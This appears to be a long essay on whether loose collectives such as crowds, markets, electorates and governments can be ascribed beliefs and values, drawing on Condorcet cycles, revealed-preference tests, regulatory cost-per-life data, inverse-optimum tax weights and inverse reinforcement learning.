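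The St Pauls and Challenger cases suggest why observation alone is weak evidence. Ascribing attitudes to the group as a whole fitted the behavior, but ascribing them only to its members fitted about as well. A spokesperson's commitment can help distinguish these interpretations if the group keeps it after the spokesperson leaves, even though the remaining members would have preferred to do something else. The spokesperson's statement alone isn't enough, since he may be speaking only for himself.

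An interpretivist can object that a lack of evidence for something doesn't show that it is absent. Dogs don't make contracts, but we ascribe beliefs to them because their behavior is hard to predict otherwise. If a crowd were as predictable as a dog, and equally hard to predict from facts about its parts, its inability to make contracts wouldn't be a good reason to deny that it has beliefs. However, Pettit's claim is about what works in practice, so a defender of the minimal view would need to identify an actual crowd that meets these conditions.

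### Roelofs's quasi-agential groups

Luke Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, defends a category between group agents and collections of individuals. Roelofs starts from the principle that someone who desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will form an intention to take that action, unless something interferes. Roelofs then asks how this could be true of many people together. They *jointly* desire something if each of them (or nearly all, in a large population) desires it and they are disposed to form a joint intention when they jointly believe that acting together would achieve it. Roelofs defines joint belief similarly.

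The difference between a joint desire and one that people merely have in common becomes clear when everybody wants something, everybody knows how to get it, and they still don't try. Roelofs gives three conditions for avoiding this:

- **Shared knowledge.** Five friends would each like to go to a bar together, but none knows that the others would too, so they all stay at home. People need some means of communicating and must be willing to reveal what they want and believe.
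- **Coordination.** Two people want to meet but can't contact each other to settle on a place. People must be able to agree on plans that fit together, and be willing to spend time doing so.
- **Incentives.** Everyone wants the result, but each would rather leave the work to the others. People need sufficient motives to do their part, such as rewards, punishments or a strong desire for the joint action to succeed.

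Roelofs calls a group *quasi-agential* if it meets these conditions to a high degree and its members also agree about a lot. A village of a hundred people who talk regularly and care about one another might qualify, even without formal institutions. Such a group tends to act on its joint beliefs and desires, but Roelofs does not count it as a full agent, because nothing ensures that its attitudes are consistent. It also has no attitude on subjects about which its members disagree. Reducing one problem makes the other worse. If we count majority beliefs as joint beliefs, contradictions become more likely, but if we require unanimity, there may be few joint beliefs.

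He admits that an account of the individuals could in principle explain everything a quasi-agential group does, but it would have to cover what each person thinks about the others, what they think about her, and so on. An explanation in terms of joint attitudes leaves this out. That is a reasonable defense against Backes's predictive power challenge, but it doesn't give the minimal view what it needs. Joint attitudes belong to the people together and require nearly all of them to share the attitude, so a joint desire can never be one that the members lack.

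Other philosophers go further than Roelofs. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* lists universities, nation states and "perhaps even some mobs, crowds, and riots" as paradigm group agents. But its account of how group agency feels fits the St Pauls crowd poorly. On its account, members typically find the group's goals hard to grasp and impossible to revise, and may feel alienated from what they do on its behalf, as when a university administrator's daily work seems remote from the values that led her to take the job. The St Pauls participants apparently saw their targets as following from who they were, which looks more like what the paper calls joint action. The paper's description of group agency might better fit someone swept along by a mob toward a goal she doesn't share, if the mob has a goal at all.

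### A verdict on each case

The St Pauls crowd comes closest to satisfying Roelofs's conditions. People in the same streets could see what the others were attacking, and a shared identity gave them similar ideas about who deserved to be attacked and a motive to take part. That identity justifies ascribing a joint desire to the participants, though the desire covered only a few kinds of target and probably lasted no longer than the riot. Nothing Reicher found requires ascribing a separate desire to the crowd itself.

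The market has the best claim to a belief but almost no claim to a desire, because the price mechanism combines traders' scattered information into one figure without giving them a common goal to use it for. That figure is an aggregate belief in List's sense, and sometimes a very good one. Roelofs notes that if everyone wants to be the one who gets the cake, they don't all want the same thing. Traders are in that position, since each wants a profit for himself, often at another trader's expense.

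In the electorate's case, the voting rules matter most, because they can combine separate choices into an outcome that few voters chose. Election results show which candidates won and by how much, but they are bad evidence that the electorate wanted the combined outcome. The desire that commentators inferred from these results failed to predict later elections.

The intentional stance fails for humanity because of incentives. Roelofs mentions climate change among the problems that social scientists have modeled as failures of collective action, in which people want the same outcome but won't each make the sacrifices needed to achieve it. Most people might sincerely want a stable climate and know that most others do too, but that wouldn't tell us much about how much carbon humanity will emit next year.

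## When a population's behavior is incoherent

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. An observer can't use these choices to predict which she will take when offered all three, because she has passed over each drink for another. Contradictory beliefs cause the same problem. If she believed both that the bank was open and that it was closed, her wish to withdraw money would give her a reason to go there and a reason to stay at home.

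Davidson and Dennett both allowed for some irrationality. Davidson thought we can recognize a belief as irrational only against a background of beliefs that make sense, so inconsistency has to be the exception. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he explained lapses by supposing that a mind has fairly coherent parts that can affect one another without giving one another reasons. Dennett's interpreter lowers her standard of rationality as mistakes appear. Neither philosopher set a limit on how much irrationality is acceptable. Wang, Graf and Werner, in *An Operational Definition of Institutional Beliefs*, propose a way to measure group beliefs in experiments and put the tolerance for error at about 10%, though Dennett's theory doesn't imply that figure.

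These allowances are for people who make mistakes. A population can contradict itself even if every member is perfectly consistent.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Three voters rank three uses for a budget surplus:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tax cut | Hospitals | Repaying debt |
| Ben | Hospitals | Repaying debt | Tax cut |
| Cara | Repaying debt | Tax cut | Hospitals |

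Ana and Cara prefer the tax cut to hospitals, Ana and Ben prefer hospitals to repaying debt, and Ben and Cara prefer repaying debt to the tax cut. Each majority is two to one, and together the majorities form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle* after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

If the voters choose between two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the final choice. If they start with the tax cut and hospitals, the tax cut wins but then loses to repaying debt. If they start with hospitals and debt, the tax cut is the final choice, and if they start with the tax cut and debt, hospitals are. Someone who saw only one of these meetings might say that the group wanted its final choice most, although a majority would have preferred something else. Every result can be predicted from the voters' rankings and the order of the votes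 (assuming nobody votes strategically), without ascribing any preference to the group.

Majorities can also hold contradictory beliefs, as on List's three-person panel. In the best-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. They agree that he does if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
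|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for damages and a majority rejects the damages. The court will order the defendant to pay if it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from those votes, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. An observer who knows all three judges' opinions still can't predict the ruling without knowing the procedure.

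Pettit uses the dilemma to argue that some groups have minds of their own. A political party, like List's court, sometimes has to overrule a majority of its members, since otherwise its policies could undermine one another. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, distinguishes two ways of arguing from this need for consistency. The explanatory argument is that our best theory of social events has to include group minds. Roth considers it vulnerable because many social scientists explain the same events through individuals. The practical argument starts from the position of the members, who have a goal they can't achieve unless they make the group's decisions consistent.

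Only the explanatory argument is available for loose collectives, because nobody has the job of making the public's opinions consistent. Suppose a country with a balanced budget has three voters. The first wants lower taxes, lower spending and no deficit. The second wants the same taxes, the same spending and no deficit. The third wants lower taxes and the same spending, and accepts a deficit. A pollster who asked about each issue separately would find majorities for lower taxes, the same spending and no deficit. Each voter's views are consistent, but a columnist reading the poll might conclude that the public is confused.

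### Shoppers whose total contradicts itself

People can produce the same kind of contradiction by shopping, without voting on anything. A spends all his money on bread, and B spends all hers on cheese. Between one week and the next, both the prices and their incomes change:

| | Price of bread, cheese | Income of A, B | Loaves and cheeses bought | Total spent | Cost of the other week's goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
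| Week 1 | $1, $2 | $2, $8 | 2 and 4 | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2, $1 | $8, $2 | 4 and 2 | $10 | $8 |

In week 1, A and B together bought two loaves and four cheeses when they could have had four loaves and two cheeses for less. If one person had done all the shopping, we would infer that she preferred the combination she bought. From the week 2 purchases, we would infer the opposite preference. But neither A nor B changed their mind. A had more of the money in week 2, so together they spent more on bread.

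Economists test for such contradictions with the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). Someone who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. These comparisons can form chains, such as from x to y to z. GARP requires that if a chain leads from x to z, she never buys z when x would have cost less.

According to *Afriat's theorem*, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function fits it. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the many extensions of this 1967 result. One way to check a record is to look for a utility number *u* and a positive number *λ* for each week such that, for every pair of weeks *s* and *t*,

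*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of week *s*'s goods at week *t*'s prices − amount spent in week *t*).

For A and B, the difference in parentheses is 8 − 10 = −2 both ways, so we need *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2*λ*₂ and *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2*λ*₁. Since *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are positive, *u*₁ would have to be both less than and greater than *u*₂. Therefore no utility function fits the total, although a very simple one fits each person.

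Wang and colleagues regard revealed preference theory as a way of applying the intentional stance. Afriat's theorem makes one part of the stance precise by showing when stable desires could make sense of a set of choices. Those desires needn't be unique, since many utility functions usually fit the same choices.

### When a population shops like one person

Economists have long wanted to treat a whole country as a single *representative consumer*. In 1953, W. M. Gorman worked out the conditions under which total purchases depend only on prices and total income. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues explain in *Aggregation without the aggravation?* (2012) that everyone's spending on each good must rise linearly with income, and at the same rate for all. A millionaire and a pensioner who each receive an extra dollar must spend it in the same way. Moving money from one person to another then doesn't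 change total purchases. A and B fail this condition.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions that people with different tastes can also act like one consumer if their shares of income are fixed and each person's spending on every good rises in proportion to income. A and B meet the spending condition. If they always split $10 equally, they buy 5 loaves and 2.5 cheeses in week 1, and 2.5 loaves and 5 cheeses in week 2. Each combination would have cost $12.50 in the other week, so the contradiction disappears. Their total is exactly what a single shopper would buy if she liked both foods and spent half her money on each, even though neither A nor B would ever buy both.

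Few economists would find either set of conditions plausible, according to Kirman. Without them, the rationality of individuals guarantees very little about the total. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the 1970s for *excess demand*, which is what people want to have minus what they already own. If all consumers are rational in the textbook sense, their total excess demand has three properties:

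- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Surprisingly, any function with these properties, however erratic, is also the total excess demand of some possible population of rational consumers, as long as no price gets too close to zero. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that this remains true even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

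Differences between people can make their collective behavior more coherent. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which very widely spread preferences make total demand well behaved, even if individuals do no more than stay within their budgets. Coherent collective behavior therefore doesn't show that the individuals are coherent. It also doesn't show that anything coordinated them, as List's example of betting prices illustrates.

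A group can also contradict itself when it makes choices over time. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, recall their earlier finding that adding up the utilities of people who discount the future at different rates produces inconsistent plans. Suppose one person values a benefit half as much for each year of delay, another values it 90% as much, and together they choose whatever gives the greatest total utility. If they can have 10 units each in five years or 13 units each in six, they choose to wait for the 13, because the totals are about 6.2 and 7.1. When the fifth year arrives, the totals are 20 and 18.2, so they take the 10. The group reverses its choice even though the impatient person always preferred the 10 and the patient person always preferred the 13.

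The newer paper proves a more general result. If people differ in how patient they are or how much they dislike risk, adding up their utilities almost never gives a utility function of the same standard type as theirs. So we can't assume that a group has the same kind of preferences as its members.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

If a population's combined purchases satisfy GARP, an observer can construct a representative consumer whose choices match them. Kirman objects that this consumer may prefer one situation to another even though everyone in the population prefers the second. Gorman made the same point when he called the representative "rather an odd chap", as likely as not to be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

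An invented case shows how this can happen, with simpler arithmetic than the numerical example by Michael Jerison that Kirman cites. C wants only bread. D wants both bread and cheese, and his utility is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses, so he always spends half his income on each.

| | Price of bread, cheese | C buys | D buys | Total | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
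| Week 1 | $1, $1 | 40 loaves | 5 loaves, 5 cheeses | 45 loaves, 5 cheeses | $50 |
| Week 2 | $1, $9 | 9 loaves | 36 loaves, 4 cheeses | 45 loaves, 4 cheeses | $81 |
| Week 3 | $1, $9 | 42 loaves | 18 loaves, 2 cheeses | 60 loaves, 2 cheeses | $78 |

The representative prefers week 1 to week 2, because week 1's total includes an extra cheese and just as much bread. She also prefers week 2 to week 3, because in week 2 she spent $81 when week 3's goods would have cost only $78. She therefore prefers week 1 to week 3. No purchase contradicts this ranking, so the totals satisfy GARP. But C and D both prefer week 3 to week 1, because in week 3 C has more bread and D's utility is 36 instead of 25.

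The ranking goes wrong because it relies on week 2, when D was rich and C was poor. C and D would disagree about whether week 2 was better than week 1, but the totals don't show who got what. Changing the shares of income makes the example easy to construct, but it isn't necessary, since the two people in Jerison's example have fixed shares.

Cherchye and colleagues distinguish a *positive* representative consumer, whose choices match the population's total, from a *normative* one, whose preferences also measure how well off the people are. The minimal view needs only the positive kind, because it ascribes desires in order to predict behavior. A government that chose between week 1 and week 3 by asking what the representative wants would need the normative kind.

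Even the positive kind can stop matching the group's behavior when a policy changes. Kirman describes a model by Kupiec and Sharpe in which regulators make investors put up more of their own money when they borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only some investors. One hypothetical investor can match the total before the rule and another can match it afterward, but the two differ, so the first is a poor guide to the rule's effects. This is awkward for the minimal view, since predicting the effects of a change was one of the better reasons to ascribe attitudes to a group.

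### Tests on real consumers

The theorems show that a total can be incoherent, not that it usually is. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), Hal Varian applied GARP to postwar figures for total US consumption and found no violation, so the whole country's purchases could have been those of one rational shopper.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because incomes were growing. Suppose A and B had $30 to spend in week 2 instead of $10. Whatever they bought would have cost more than $10 at week 1's prices, so they couldn't have afforded it in week 1. No contradiction could arise, even if they had chosen at random. Echenique, Lee and Shum mention this as a well-known weakness of GARP, which often can't detect irrational behavior when spending varies much more than prices.

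Whether U.S. consumption looks coherent also depends on how statisticians prepare the figures. *Revealed Preference and Time Series Analyses of U.S. Macroeconomic Aggregates* (2004) repeats Varian's tests on consumption data compiled by the national accounts' old and new methods. The change in method affects whether the data satisfy GARP, as does the choice between annual and more frequent figures. Annual totals make the test less likely to catch a violation.

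The same thesis finds that average hours of housework also fit the choices of one rational agent. Over the period, a growing number of women took paid jobs. Describing the population as one person who gradually decided to do less housework leaves out whose lives were changing.

Cherchye and colleagues tested households directly, using records of 342 Spanish couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labor force. The records contained five observations of each couple's spending on 15 kinds of goods. Tested separately, 326 of the couples passed, but with only five observations each, this is fairly weak evidence that they were rational. The researchers also found that no single normative representative could stand for all 326. This failure is stronger evidence than the passes, because the test makes few assumptions and is easy to satisfy. It doesn't conflict with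 Varian's result, since a total can satisfy GARP without having a normative representative.

### What an interpreter can do

A contradiction in a population's behavior may not be an error, even if an interpreter would treat it as one in a person. Economists measure the size of a violation by how much money a shopper would have to have wasted for her choices to make sense. For A and B in their original two weeks, that amount is 20% of their spending, yet they wasted nothing, since each of them bought exactly what they wanted. A person's slips also tend to be irregular, whereas A and B will produce the same reversal whenever money moves between them and prices change in the same way. An observer who can predict a population's contradictions from who has the money has a better theory than one who treats them as errors.

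She could instead ascribe attitudes only on a narrow subject. Kirman mentions Duncan Black's finding that some patterns of preference prevent majority cycles. For example, if people disagree only about the tax rate, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favorite, no cycle can arise, and the middle voter's favorite beats every other rate. So it can be coherent to say the public prefers a tax rate of 20% to any other, even when its views on taxes, spending and debt are inconsistent taken together.

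Wang and colleagues take a similar approach to what they call *institutional beliefs*, such as beliefs about traffic rules or trade policy. They hold that these beliefs belong mainly to groups because only groups face the problems the beliefs concern. Their operational definition requires that the choices serve a goal, that the beliefs and desires be reasonable in the circumstances, and that the analysis allow for some error. To find out what the group believes, an experimenter studies the choices individuals make as members of the group, within the shared problem.

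A shared problem makes conflict less likely but doesn't guarantee a coherent result, since the three judges were considering a single case under the same law. An interpreter can avoid contradictions by narrowing the subject, but the narrower it is, the less informative the coherence is and the less we can predict from the ascription. A single choice can't contradict anything, and a regulator with inconsistent rules can look consistent if we examine only one industry.

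Splitting an incoherent population into coherent groups lets us ascribe beliefs and values to a wider range of subjects. Davidson similarly divided an irrational mind into coherent parts. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025) describes how economists sort people into types so that one model of choice fits everyone of the same type. They hope that a few types will be enough to cover the population. The paper applies a new test of this kind to grocery spending.

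Cherchye and colleagues first sorted 326 Spanish couples by characteristics such as age, schooling and number of children. This produced 52 groups, 34 of which had more than one couple. None of those 34 had a normative representative, even when the group had only two couples. When the researchers then sorted the couples by how they spent their money, they needed between 90 and 103 representatives, or about one for every three couples. At that point there is little to gain from ascribing preferences to groups instead of couples. A divided person still has one body whose actions need a single explanation, but nothing similar holds these groups together.

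The remaining option is to withdraw some or all of the ascription. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara also consider building a palace for the president, and all three rank it last. An observer can't say which of the other proposals the group likes best, but she can say that the group prefers any of them to the palace, and predict that the palace will lose whatever the order of the votes. The group preference is safe to ascribe because everyone agrees, so Quinton would accept it too, as a statement about the members.

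A and B with equal incomes are a better example for the minimal view, because their total shows a liking for both foods that neither of them has. But that liking depends on how they divide their money. If A's share rises, the pair will seem to have developed a taste for bread.

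## Inferring what a society values from its rules and spending

A population's combined purchases can be inconsistent, since nobody coordinates them. Governments at least partly coordinate their rules and budgets, and economists have used these to work out how much a society values a human life, or how much more it cares about a poor person's dollar than a rich person's. They infer an *implied valuation*, the value a decision-maker would need to place on something for its decisions to make sense.

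### From a decision to a price

Suppose a rule would cost $200 million a year and prevent 40 deaths a year, or $5 million per death prevented. A government that adopts it acts as if preventing a death is worth at least $5 million. If the same government rejects another rule that would cost $8 million per death prevented, it acts as if preventing a death is worth less than $8 million. Together, the two decisions imply a value between $5 million and $8 million.

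Now suppose the government also adopts a rule that costs $150 million per death. That decision requires a value of at least $150 million and the rejection requires one below $8 million, so no single value makes sense of both. A set of decisions fits a value *v* only if

highest cost per death among adopted rules ≤ *v* < lowest cost per death among rejected rules.

This is much like testing a shopper's purchases for contradictions, with rules in place of groceries.

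The inference assumes that the government believed the figures, was free to decide either way, and cared only about deaths and costs. The last assumption often fails. In 2012 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on mercury from power plants that would cost $9.6 billion a year. The only benefit of reducing mercury that the EPA expressed in dollars came to about $5 million, but it also expected tens of billions of dollars in other benefits, mostly because the same equipment would remove fine particles from the air. Someone who looked only at mercury would greatly overestimate how much the agency valued reducing it.

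Averages can mislead too. Suppose a weaker version of the $200 million rule would have prevented 30 of the 40 deaths for $60 million. The stricter version prevents another 10 deaths for an extra $140 million, or $14 million each. If the government considered both versions, choosing the stricter one implies that it values preventing a death at $14 million or more.

### Forty-four regulations

The best-known data of this kind come from *A Review of the Record* (1986) by John Morrall, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules for the White House. Morrall compared 44 rules meant to prevent deaths. Agencies had adopted 26, rejected eight and not yet decided on the other ten.

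He started with the agencies' own estimates and lowered some of the benefits that looked exaggerated. For example, he often assumed that a safety rule would prevent half of the relevant accidents when the agency had assumed it would prevent them all. He counted 50 avoided hospitalizations, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one avoided death. He also discounted future costs and future lives by 10% a year.

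The cost per life saved ranged from $100,000, for a 1967 rule on car steering columns, to $72 billion, for a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces. The median was $2 million for the adopted rules and $289 million for the rejected ones.

The decisions pass the test above, although many scholars have cited this range as evidence that the government doesn't set its priorities rationally. In *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a copy of Morrall's table, every adopted rule costs $132 million or less per life saved and every rejected rule costs $142 million or more, so a value of $135 million would fit all 34 decisions.

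These decisions don't show that the United States valued a life at $135 million. Half of the adopted rules cost about $2 million or less per life saved, and adopting a cheap rule is compatible with any higher value. The upper bound comes entirely from the eight rejected rules, which were all extremely expensive. A government that valued a life at $135 million would look for many more ways to save lives at $10 million or $50 million each, but the table omits measures that no agency formally considered.

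The value also failed to predict later decisions. It implied that the agencies would drop the three most expensive proposals, but in 1987 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a formaldehyde standard. If that standard cost anything like $72 billion per life saved, no single value fits the agencies' decisions any longer.

In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticized Morrall's figures themselves, pointing out that many of the most expensive rules never took effect and that his adjustments made the rules look much more expensive than the agencies thought. Morrall estimated that OSHA's limit on arsenic in workplaces would save 11.7 lives a year, but discounting reduced this to about 0.35, because cancer takes decades to develop. The rule cost $92.5 million per life saved in his table, but would have cost about $2.8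 million without discounting the lives.

Heinzerling calculates from the agencies' own estimates that all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. At least six of the rejected rules must therefore have cost less than that, which lowers the upper bound on the implied value of a life from $142 million to below $5 million.

Estimates of what society pays had changed before. In 1981 an article in the magazine *Regulation* asked what society was "in fact paying" to prevent cancer deaths, and answered with figures by Morrall and Ivy Broder. Morrall's own figures five years later were far higher:

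| OSHA standard | Cost per cancer death averted, 1981 article | Cost per life saved, Morrall in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | $20.2 million | $92.5 million |
| Coke ovens | $4.5 million | $61.8 million |
| Acrylonitrile | $3.5 million | $37.6 million |
| Asbestos (1972) | Below $0.2 million | $7.4 million |

Inflation can't explain differences this large. The order of the four standards stayed the same, so an observer could be fairly confident that OSHA accepted a higher cost per life for arsenic than for asbestos, but couldn't tell what it thought a life was worth.

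Morrall defends discounting lives. If we discount costs but not lives, he argues, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years looks better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 lives now. Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, also defends discounting against Heinzerling. But which discount rate is right for policy is a separate question from which rate OSHA used. If OSHA counted a life saved in 30 years as a whole life, even mistakenly, it thought it was paying about $2.8 million per life for the arsenic rule. To infer how much OSHA valued a life, an observer has to know what it believed about cancer and how much it cared about the future, which is itself a value that the decision to adopt the rule doesn't reveal.

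### Five hundred life-saving measures

Tengs and colleagues (1995) assembled a much longer list. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* gives the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures, drawn from published economic analyses. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, controlling chloroform from paper mills, would have cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

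We can't infer anyone's values from these figures without knowing which measures the country adopted, so Tengs and her colleague John Graham asked experts how fully it had implemented 185 of them. According to a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, the country had fully implemented controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million per year of life saved. Yet 20% of black newborns were not screened for sickle cell anemia, although screening cost only $236 per year of life saved. If we treat both as decisions, the first implies that a year of life is worth at least $5.4 million, and the second that it is worth less than $236. The report also found no relationship between the cost-effectiveness of 139 proposed regulations and whether the government implemented them.

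Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, disputes the data on implementation. The 185 measures included 90 environmental ones, and the EPA had never implemented 79 of those. Yet Tengs stated that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unimplemented, so it must have counted at least 59 measures that no agency required as partly or fully in force. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, measures the EPA never issued might still have been partly implemented. Heinzerling thinks it implausible that companies would voluntarily pay for such expensive controls.

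She also found that the longer list counted some measures twice. Controlling arsenic at glass plants is listed at $2.3 million per year of life in one entry and at $51 million in another, because two analysts had made different estimates. An observer who mistook the two entries for separate decisions could wrongly infer that the decisions contradicted each other.

The sickle cell example also has a problem that better data wouldn't solve, which is that probably nobody decided a fifth of black newborns should go unscreened. The gap is more likely the combined result of what many states, hospitals and parents did for their own reasons. An agency that rejects a rule has at least considered it, but a country can fail to do something without anyone having decided against it.

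### The price people put on their own risks

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is easy to confuse with an implied valuation. It is based on willingness to pay, which Graham and Vaupel (1981) describe as how much individuals would pay to reduce their own chance of dying by a small amount. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $117 to reduce that chance by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $11.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $11.7 million. Economists often estimate it from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Morrall counted 16 careful studies of what people will pay to reduce risks. Their estimates ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million, with a median of $1.7 million.

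A VSL summarizes individuals' choices about their own risks, so it is an aggregate attitude in List's sense. An agency can use it when deciding whether to adopt a rule. An observer infers an implied valuation afterward from the agency's decisions about other people's risks. The two agree if the agency adopts every rule that costs less per death prevented than the VSL and no others. They can differ widely if a statute requires stricter rules.

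The EPA has used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). In January 2026, in a rule on power plants, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still estimates what its rules cost industry. The agency said its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision" (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). Under the previous administration, the EPA had estimated that each dollar spent on reducing fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026).

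The Stanford economist Marshall Burke said the administration had literally put zero value on human life. The EPA denied this, saying it still considers health effects even when it doesn't express them in dollars.

Burke's conclusion doesn't follow from the change in accounting alone. The EPA's decisions would imply a value of zero only if it refused to prevent deaths even when doing so cost almost nothing. If it weakens a rule and this saves industry $100 million and causes 20 more deaths each year, the decision implies a value of at most $5 million per death, whether or not the EPA's analysis puts a dollar figure on the deaths. This inference also assumes that the EPA expected the deaths. An agency that doubts the estimates could approve the same change while valuing each life as highly as before.

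The omission may still influence later decisions. Richard Revesz, a law professor interviewed in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), argues that benefits with no dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. If he is right, the EPA's future decisions will imply a lower value of life, even if nobody at the agency comes to care less about people's health.

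Outside analysts can still do the calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing standards for power plants and light-duty vehicles will cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution. That figure may be more accurate than the EPA's own beliefs about the harm, but it is a poor basis for inferring what the EPA values because it may differ from those beliefs.

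### Welfare weights in a tax schedule

A tax schedule seems to contain more information than a list of rules, because it sets a rate for every income. Economists who design taxes usually choose *welfare weights* first, then work out which schedule would be best given those weights. The weight at a given income is how much the government values an extra dollar for someone with that income, compared with a dollar of public money. The *inverse-optimum* method instead starts with the actual schedule and works out which weights would make it the best one.

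The reasoning resembles the bounds on the value of a life. Suppose the government could lower taxes slightly for people who earn about $300,000. People who earn a little less would have a reason to earn more, and people who earn a little more would have a reason to earn less. There are more people just below $300,000 than just above it, so total earnings may well rise, and the tax on those extra earnings would offset part of the cut. Suppose each dollar of tax cut would therefore cost the government only 55 cents. If the government declines to cut the tax, it must value a dollar for these people at no more than 55 cents. If it also declines to raise the tax, it must value the dollar at no less than 55 cents, so the weight is 0.55.

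In a simple version, which ignores people who stop working altogether and assumes that the tax rate is constant around the income in question, the weight is

*g* = 1 − *e* × *α* × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Here *t* is the tax rate on an extra dollar of earnings, and *e* is the percentage by which earnings rise when the share of that dollar people keep rises by 1%. The number *α* measures how quickly the number of people at each income falls as income rises. It is −1 where slightly higher and slightly lower incomes are equally common, and about 1.5 near the top of the U.S. income distribution. The table uses invented tax rates.

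| | Tax rate | *α* | Weight if *e* = 0.3 | Weight if *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest incomes | 30% | −1 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Top incomes | 50% | 1.5 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

With the higher value of *e*, the weight on top incomes is negative, as if the government would pay to make the rich poorer. In *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro (2012) found that the French system implied negative weights for the richest people under some plausible assumptions about how strongly people respond to taxes. Perhaps French officials wanted the rich to be worse off. They may equally have believed that high taxes discourage work less than Bourguignon and Spadaro assumed, in which case the same schedule implies a positive weight. We can't tell which from the tax schedule alone, because the schedule depends on what officials believed as well as what they wanted.

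Nathaniel Hendren's *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (2020) applied the method to U.S. tax returns from 2012 and found that the weights for the poor were roughly 1.5 to 2 times those for the rich. Hendren interprets the weights as costs, since the government could turn $1 of benefit for the poor into about $1.50 to $2 of benefit for the rich by making taxes less progressive. These costs don't depend on why Congress chose the tax rates, so his interpretation doesn't require anyone to hold the values that the weights suggest.

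### Goals and mistakes

Computer scientists study a more general version of the problem. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behavior and looks for a reward function, a rule assigning rewards, that the behavior would maximize. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell point out that many reward functions fit any given behavior. One assigns the same reward to everything, which makes all behavior optimal, much as a constant utility function made everything an agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition. Ng and Russell therefore prefer reward functions under which the observed behavior does clearly better than the alternatives.

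Even that assumes that the behavior is optimal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model behavior as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behavior and may include any number of biases. They show that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so an observer who is free to assume any pattern of mistakes can ascribe any goal.

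Choosing the simplest combination of goal and planner doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd combinations are always about as simple as the simplest one available. Applied to an agency that issues strict rules on cancer and neglects cheap safety measures, they would be:

- The agency has no goals and just behaves this way.
- Its goal is to behave exactly as it does, and it pursues that goal perfectly.
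- Its goal is to avoid behaving as it does, and it fails at every opportunity.

A more sensible explanation is that the agency wants to save lives but overestimates the risk of cancer. That explanation is probably more complicated than any of the three, since it has to describe both a goal and a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get them by observing more behavior.

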